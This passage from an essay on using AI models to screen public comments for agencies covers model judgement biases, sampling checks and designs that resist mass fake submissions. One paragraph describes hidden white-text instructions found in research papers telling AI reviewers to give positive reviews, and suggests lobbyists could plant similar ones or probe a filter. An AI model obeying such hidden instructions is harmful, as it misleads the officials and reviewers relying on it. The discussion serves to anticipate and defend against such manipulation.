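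Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' probabilities by up to 25 points. The models also overrated proposals that answered the question neatly. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, but on only 60 percent of all pairs, so it must have done much worse than chance on the 18 pairs in which both answered the same question. This is a bad sign for using models to screen public comments, which all respond to the same proposed rule.

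The researchers agreed with one another 77 percent of the time, but only on clear cases and after discussion. Before discussion, and with unsure judgements included, they agreed just 53 percent of the time. The comparison is therefore between models working alone and people who had worked in pairs. Experts who skimmed a pile of ordinary submissions on their own might not do much better than the models.

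In a larger test, *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 leading models to judge whether the methods in 1,099 real machine-learning proposals were sound. According to the paper's summary, the models had a different weakness in that they were persistently too optimistic. An optimistic filter would waste officials' time on weak comments, but would exclude fewer good ones than a harsh filter. Neither this test nor TASTE used public comments, which are often less technical.

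People will also tailor their comments to the filter once they know it exists. In 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers containing hidden instructions, some in white text on a white background, that told AI reviewers to give a positive review. A lobbying firm could hide similar instructions in its comments, or send a hundred versions of a comment to find out what gets through.

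AI is more useful for tasks that a person can check. It can group similar comments, translate them, or flag a cited study that doesn't seem to exist. If an agency lets a model set comments aside, staff should read a random sample of them. Suppose a model sets aside 9,000 comments and staff read 200. If four of the 200 contain an important point, the model has probably set aside about 180 such comments in total, and the agency should change the filter.

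### Open access or open counting?

Fake participation does the most damage when anyone can comment and the number of comments affects the decision. The air-quality board may have been in that position. An open call is much less exposed, because submitting a thousand false applications won't win a seat if the organiser interviews finalists and checks their records. Applicants can still have AI do a written test for them, so a supervised test is safer than one taken at home. A citizens' assembly that meets in person is safer still.

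Ending public comment wouldn't remove the problem. Officials would still meet trade groups and campaigns whose funding they may not know, and outsiders would have even less chance of noticing.

The objection that a small agency can't read unlimited submissions holds for nearly every open-access design, because sending a submission now takes almost no effort but judging it still takes time. Limits on length, a short form for the main claim and the evidence, and a cap of one submission per verified person help. Small deposits, refunded if the submission is serious, would deter spam but also people with little money.

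An agency could also use open comments only to collect arguments, and survey a random sample of residents to find out how many people agree with them. Comment periods tend to combine these two jobs. If they were separated, a campaign that sent 20,000 emails with the same complaint would add one argument without changing the measure of public support.
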